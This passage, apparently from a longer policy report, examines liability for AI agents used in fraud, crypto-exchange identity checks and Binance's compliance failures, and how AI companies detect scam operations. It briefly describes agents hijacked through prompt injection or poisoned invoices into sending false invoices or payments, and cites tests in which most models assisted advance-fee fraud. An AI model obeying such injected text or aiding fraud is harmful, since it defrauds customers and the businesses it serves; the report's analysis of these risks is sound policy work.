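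Whether a court can rely on the programmer's state of mind depends on the kind of program. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the programmer's intentions were a fair guide to what it did. The person who sets up an AI agent writes a few lines of instructions and cannot foresee each sentence it will send. A court that looked only at that person's state of mind would excuse most of the lies that agents invent.

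Civil liability does not always require intent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot misinformed the customer about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care over what the chatbot told people. The award was only about C$800, including interest and fees. A claim like this is useful only against a company that customers can find and that pays its debts.

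### Proposals for operators, developers and registers

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that the law should stop searching for intent in AI cases and instead hold the people and companies that use AI to objective standards of conduct, as it does when an employer entrusts work to someone else. A business would then be liable for a false promise by its AI agent whether or not anyone meant it to lie. California has adopted part of this idea. Since January 2026, defendants in its civil courts who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer use the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

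Holding operators liable is hardest to justify when they are victims too. If a fraudster hijacks a florist's agent through prompt injection and makes it send false invoices to the florist's customers, strict liability would make the florist pay for a crime that a large software company could have done more to prevent. The fraudster would pay nothing unless the police found him. A rule based on reasonable care would let the florist avoid liability by setting sensible limits on the agent, though customers would then bear more of the loss.

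Negligence could also apply to the companies that develop the models. Bryan Choi writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that its advantage is that it focuses on the conduct of the people who build AI systems instead of the properties of the software. Comparisons between models could help a court decide what reasonable care requires. In Squire's tests, most models usually accepted advance payment but one always refused, so a developer could not easily claim that nothing better was possible. But a model that always refuses would also turn away many honest sellers, so constant refusal is not necessarily the right standard.

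The main objection is that victims would struggle to win. They would have to show which model a scammer used and that a safer one would have prevented the loss, which is hard to prove because the scammer could have switched to a competitor's model the same afternoon. American courts also generally refuse negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, which is what most scam victims suffer. Europe's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software but only compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a victim who was tricked into sending money would usually have to sue under another law.

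Registration would make it easier to find someone to hold liable. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that other parties can check, linked to information such as its past incidents. A bank that received an unusual instruction from an agent could look up who was behind it, and fraud investigators could see whether the same agent had caused trouble elsewhere.

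Fraudsters would have little reason to register, and those with open-weight models could run agents without telling anyone. Registration would therefore stop scams only if platforms, shops and banks refused to deal with unregistered agents, and even then an agent posing as a human customer would not reveal that it was an agent. Registration would work better for honest agents that other people hijack. Chan and colleagues also discuss the privacy risk that a permanent identifier could let companies follow everything a person's agent does.

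Some lawyers would go further and make the agent itself legally responsible. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, as companies have. An agent could then own assets, hold insurance and be sued. But unless the law required a minimum amount of money behind each agent, an operator could put every scam in the name of a different agent with no assets, much as Morocoin's operators used shell companies.

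## Identity checks at crypto exchanges and at AI companies

Crypto exchanges must find out who their customers are before serving them, and a register of agents would extend this duty from people to software. Scammers use AI companies' products for conversation and code, yet these companies often ask a new customer for little more than an email address and a payment card.

### How exchanges became chokepoints

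Exchanges sell coins to victims, most of whom have to buy them before they can send any, and change USDT into ordinary money for scammers, who can rarely spend it directly. In 2013 FinCEN said that companies exchanging crypto for customers were money services businesses, the legal category that includes money-transfer firms. That brought them under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires them to register and guard against money laundering. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, extended similar duties to crypto companies worldwide, though countries have adopted them at different speeds.

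A crypto exchange begins with a know-your-customer check, which establishes a customer's name, usually from an identity document and a photograph. The exchange can then screen the name against sanctions lists and tell police whom to question. It must also monitor what the customer does afterward. In the United States, it must send FinCEN a suspicious-activity report about any transaction of $2,000 or more that it suspects involves crime. The law protects the exchange from lawsuits over the report and forbids it to tell the customer about it.

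Another duty, the travel rule, requires exchanges to pass on the names of the sender and recipient with a transfer. Suppose a victim asks one exchange to send $5,000 in ether to an account at another. The blockchain identifies them only by address, so the first exchange must separately send the second the names of the victim and the intended recipient. If the victim named a trading company but the account belongs to a student, the second exchange can see the mismatch and hold the payment. The American rule starts at $3,000, while the EU has applied its version to transfers of any size between crypto companies since the end of 2024.

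When a customer sends crypto to a private wallet, there is no company at the other end to receive the names. For such transfers above €1,000, EU exchanges must assess whether the customer controls the wallet. A victim paying a scammer would not control it, which gives the exchange a reason to ask questions.

### What Binance had failed to do

Binance, the largest exchange, ignored most of these duties for years. FinCEN (2023) found that from its launch in July 2017 until August 2021, anyone could open an account with only an email address. These customers could withdraw just under two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000. A mixing service called BestMixer moved more than $40 million without showing identification by spreading its money over several accounts and making thousands of transactions of between 1.9 and 2 bitcoin. In 2018, a contractor warned Binance that a major hacking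 group also seemed to be staying just below the limit.

An exchange could identify a customer and still not know who was trading through that customer's account. Binance let brokers open unlimited sub-accounts for their own clients, and until the end of 2021 it did not ask the brokers to confirm that they checked those clients. Whole exchanges operated through such accounts. One of them, the Russian-linked Garantex, had nearly 100,000 transfers to and from Binance in three years. These included more than $100 million in potentially suspicious transactions, none of which Binance reported.

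Binance never filed a suspicious-activity report. The IRS says Binance should have reported well over 100,000 suspicious transactions, and that its chief compliance officer told staff the chief executive's policy was not to report them. Until at least August 2021, Binance pressed American investigators who wanted records to sign a promise to cover any resulting losses. It also had a procedure for contacting its biggest customers when police took an interest in them. Staff were not to tell these customers to run, but mentioning the investigation was "usually a good enough hint".

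The US Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* explains why Binance was lax about identity checks. Changpeng Zhao, the company's founder and chief executive, knew that the checks would drive some customers away. Compliance staff understood that lax checks attracted money launderers, and one joked that Binance needed a banner asking "is washing drug money too hard these days".

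In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion profit it had made from American users. FinCEN announced a $3.4 billion penalty, which overlaps with that sum because the Justice Department credited about $1.8 billion of its own penalty towards settlements with other agencies. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, resigned and served four months in prison.

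### Binance under two monitors

The settlements also required Binance to leave the American market completely and to stop trading monero, a coin whose ledger hides who paid whom. Two outside monitors were to check that it reformed. Frances McLeod reports to the Justice Department for a three-year term that began in 2024, according to Forensic Risk Alliance's *DOJ appoints FRA Founding Partner Frances McLeod as Independent Compliance Monitor*. Sharon Cohen Levin of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports to FinCEN for five years. If Binance breaks the terms, the Treasury can demand a further $150 million, about 3.5% of what the company has already paid.

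Bloomberg's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025) described talks about ending McLeod's monitoring early, and President Trump pardoned Zhao a month later. But the monitor was still in place a year after those talks, according to Daodu's *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (2026).

In early 2026, Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported that more than $1 billion had moved through Binance to wallets linked to Iran, and that the company had dismissed investigators who raised concerns. A letter from ten members of Congress led by Casten and Meeks (2026) gives a reported total of $1.7 billion, allegedly sent from an account belonging to Blessed Trust, a Hong Kong payments company. Binance says the dismissals were unrelated to Iran, and its chief executive, Richard Teng, said that no sanctions violations were found, according to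 Unchained.

If the reports are right, the identity check did not fail. Binance had a company's name on the account, and its own staff found the payments. The dispute is about what managers did next. Outsiders can hardly judge that, because neither monitor had commented publicly when Weiss (2026) reported on the matter in April in *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors*. Senator Richard Blumenthal had just written to the Justice Department to ask whether McLeod had met any obstruction or reported any misconduct, and about plans to end the monitoring early.

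Federal scrutiny has since grown. In May the Treasury asked Binance for records and staff interviews (Bloomberg, *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange*, 2026). In September the Justice Department said that companies had used the exchange to move $1.5 billion to Iran (Bonk, *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*, 2026). The department confirmed in October that it was still investigating, but it had not charged Binance or any employee (FintecDaily, 2026). A Binance spokesperson said the company has zero tolerance for sanctions violations (McKay, *Feds Reportedly Investigating Crypto Titan Binance Over Iran Sanctions*, 2026).

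These cases concern sanctions, and no published count shows whether less scam money reaches Binance than before. Changes in how Binance answers police requests matter more to scam victims. PYMNTS's *Binance Law Enforcement Cooperation Policy Frustrates Police* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that since April 2025 Binance has made foreign police send certain requests through government agencies under international treaties. Officers in five European countries said they struggled to get information except in cases of terrorism, child sexual abuse or immediate danger to life, exceptions that do not include fraud. Binance denies that its cooperation has slowed and says the change protects customers' data.

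An exchange can act far faster when the loss is its own. After the October 2026 theft from Binance, the Secret Service identified and froze some of the money within minutes. In under four weeks, the authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, almost half of what was stolen, according to the Justice Department.

### Where criminals went instead

Some fraudsters stayed on exchanges that checked identity and used false papers. *Testimony of Ari Redbord* (2025) describes a service called OnlyFake that sold AI-made passports and driving licences from 26 countries for as little as $15, and says that these had passed checks at exchanges and banks. Redbord's employer, TRM Labs, has a commercial interest in such warnings, but American Banker's account of cheap tools for opening bank accounts is consistent with his.

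Others used exchanges that asked fewer questions or acted on fewer warnings. Redbord traced money from a deepfake of Elon Musk that promoted an AI trading platform. The scammers took at least $5 million between March 2024 and January 2025 and sent most of it to a few large exchanges, especially MEXC. They did this after Binance tightened its checks, though they may never have used Binance. Smaller platforms that match buyers with sellers directly have served criminals too. According to Orrick's *FinCEN fines virtual currency platform $3.5M for BSA violations* (2025), FinCEN fined one of them $3.5 million, less than 0.7% of the more than $500 million in suspicious transactions involved.

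Decentralised exchanges ask for no identification because they are programs that swap tokens straight from the user's wallet, so no company opens an account. The best-documented case of their criminal use is a theft rather than a scam. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit. Two weeks later its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 72% of the stolen ether had gone through one such service, THORChain, and that only 3% of the money was frozen. The outcome was very different from that of the Binance theft, but nobody knows how much of the difference is due to the route and how much to faster work by investigators.

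Decentralised exchanges do not pay out cash, so scammers eventually need a person or company that does. This is why launderers on the guarantee marketplaces can charge for their services. Strict exchanges therefore did not stop scammers from cashing out, but they created work for people who already had usable accounts and probably made cashing out more expensive. Total illicit flows cannot show whether they did. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* puts illicit crypto volume at $158 billion in 2025, but wallets linked to a single Russian sanctions-evasion network handled at least $39 billion.

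### Scam operations that AI companies found

Anthropic and OpenAI publish periodic reports on people who misuse their models. In February 2025 OpenAI described accounts that translated and wrote messages for a romance-baiting network. After OpenAI shared what it knew with Meta, Meta said the activity seemed to come from a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. OpenAI's 2026 reports on the fake dating service and the Poipet network describe similar activity.

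Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered AI tools for romance scams. The bot advertised Claude, Anthropic's model, as its "high EQ model" for writing emotionally convincing messages. To Anthropic, the bot's owner was one customer with many people behind it, much as Garantex was to Binance. An identity check on the owner would have revealed nothing about the users.

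The two companies work in broadly the same way. Automated systems flag suspicious use, investigators look for related accounts, and the company bans the group and may pass details to other firms. Scammers have made detection easier by entering revealing information, as the Poipet managers did when they kept their payroll records in ChatGPT. An operation consisting of one person and an agent would have no payroll, so investigators would lack that evidence.

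A ban removes the accounts, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published evidence that victims lost less money afterwards. When OpenAI acted against the fake dating service, the gang could still have its advertisements, Telegram channels and human "mentors", and it needed only another translator. The name that the bot in Anthropic's case used for Claude implies that the bot offered other models too. The tip to Meta may have done more good than the ban, because Meta could act on the profiles the gang used to reach people.

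### A payment is easier to judge than a message

The companies see almost opposite halves of a romance-baiting scam.

| Stage | What an exchange sees | What an AI company sees |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of friendly chat | Nothing | Requests to write or translate friendly messages |
| The victim buys coins | Name, bank account and amount | Nothing |
| The victim pays | The recipient's address, which may belong to a known scam | Usually nothing |
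| The gang cashes out | The name on the receiving account | Nothing |
| The gang counts its takings | Nothing | The figures, if someone types them in |

An exchange can compare an address with a list, and a match is strong evidence. An AI company learns very little from a message asking how someone's day went, which is also why the content filters in Gressel and colleagues' test failed. Even a scammer's message is ambiguous, because potential victims paste such messages into chatbots to ask whether they are genuine. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams.

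If 100 of every million conversations are part of a scam, a filter that catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the innocent ones would flag about 10,100 conversations per million, more than 99% of them wrongly. If a social platform supplied a list of 1,000 suspicious accounts, 100 of which belonged to scammers, the same filter would flag 90 scammers and nine innocent customers. The flags would be more reliable because scammers make up a much larger share of the accounts checked, so information from platforms and exchanges may help more than a more accurate filter.

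AI companies could see more of a scam when an AI agent runs it. A scammer who asks a model to translate a friendly message reveals only that message, but an agent that runs a whole scam sends the model everything it works with, including the wallet address, the payments received and the instructions for the next victim. A company that hosts the model could check wallet addresses against the lists exchanges use, though this would catch only operators who keep using a company that runs such checks.

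### Open-weight models as private wallets

When someone uses a private wallet or an open-weight model, no company has an account it can close. But the wallet's owner usually has to go back to an exchange or a launderer to get cash, and any stablecoins in the wallet may be frozen before then. A gang that has downloaded a model never has to return to the developer, because it can send the model's messages straight to victims.

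The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, and the gap may not matter for scams. DeepSeek's models, whose files are public, were among the most successful at fraud in both Squire's simulations and those of Ren and colleagues. Closed models may keep an advantage in long, technical tasks, such as running an agent that builds its own websites and moves its own money, but a lead of months only delays scammers.

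Many people who use open-weight models rent computers from hosting companies, which could ask for identification and look for abuse. A gang can avoid these checks by buying its own hardware, but that costs more and leaves a machine for police to find. Redbord expects better home hardware to make running models this way easier. Leaving the closed models will therefore become cheaper, and identity checks that only the large AI companies apply will inconvenience fewer criminals each year.

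### What the law asks of AI companies

China already has rules on synthetic media, in effect since January 2023, that require AI companies to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity number. Its rules on generative AI from August of that year require companies that discover illegal activity to restrict the user, keep records and report the matter to the authorities. Both sets of rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to someone in Cambodia who has downloaded a Chinese model.

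No general law in the United States, the EU or Britain appears to require AI companies to identify their customers or report suspected fraud. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, but this does not tell people who owns it. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, defined mainly as deaths, damaged infrastructure and similar harm, so an ordinary scam would seldom qualify. California's law on advanced AI developers, in force since January 2026, also concerns catastrophic risks.

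The closest American proposal, from the Commerce Department in January 2024, would have required cloud computing companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers and track the training of large models. A scammer who rented one machine through an American stand-in would have passed the check.

Some companies check identities anyway. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government document before they can build on certain advanced models. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which stops a banned customer from immediately using it to verify a new one.

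### Whether AI companies should check identities

Supporters of a legal duty to check identity can point out that bans last longer when a company knows the customer's name. At Squire's prices, a $15 false document costs as much as 1,000 AI conversations. If the company notices the scam after 10,000 conversations, the document adds 0.15 cents to the cost of each. If it notices after 100, the document adds 15 cents, ten times the price of the conversation. Identity checks therefore do little without quick detection, as with Taiwan's advertisers.

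Privacy is a serious objection to identity checks at AI companies. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and requiring a legal name on every account would tie those questions to a person. Scammers can also exploit stored identity documents. In May 2025 the exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support contractors to copy the details of 69,461 customers, including images of identity documents. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick those customers out of their coins.

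A duty to report suspected fraud would also be a problem because FinCEN already received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in its 2023 fiscal year. A filter like the one above, applied to a popular chatbot, would add a large number of reports, most of them false and some about victims. A narrower duty that would suit AI companies better could require them to report wallet addresses and website names once an investigator has confirmed a scam, since an exchange can act on those without reading anyone's conversation.

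Identity checks also exclude people. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and others, such as journalists in countries that jail journalists, have good reasons not to show it. The cost of running the checks would burden small companies most, while the largest could absorb it and might welcome fewer competitors.

Lawmakers could reduce these harms by requiring identification only from customers who use a model heavily or let it send messages automatically. Binance also described its email-only accounts as a risk-based approach, and criminals responded by staying just under the two-bitcoin limit. If an AI company required identification only above $100 a month, a scammer could still hold thousands of conversations a month from each anonymous account. The threshold would have to apply to the combined use of linked accounts, which again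 requires the company to detect the links.

### Identifying the agent instead of the customer

Chan, Kolt and colleagues' identifiers for AI systems would work rather like the travel rule. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes another version of the idea, which extends website login systems so that an agent carries a credential showing whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. A bank receiving a payment order could check whether a florist had authorised the agent to pay new suppliers, and refuse the payment if not. That would settle part of the argument over consent in RUSI's invoice example.

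TRM Labs expects investigators of agent crime to ask who controlled the wallet, who configured the agent and who profited. It also suggests that missing safeguards, such as spending caps or limits on whom an agent may pay, could become evidence of negligence. For an honest business, a credential would show who controlled the wallet and who configured the agent. Like the travel rule, though, it would have gaps wherever the company at the other end of a transaction did not apply it.

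*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, proposes that an institution give each person one credential, which would prove to a website that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one. This would protect privacy far better than a passport scan, and a dating site could use it to stop one operator from running 1,000 profiles. People could still rent out their credentials, as small agencies rent out Meta advertising accounts, but each rental would give a scammer only one identity per site.

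A bank could not use any of these credentials to detect that an agent has read a poisoned invoice, because a hijacked agent still belongs to the florist and has a valid credential and permission to pay. In that case, the identity that matters is that of the person or business whose account receives the money, and the bank holding that account is already required to know it.
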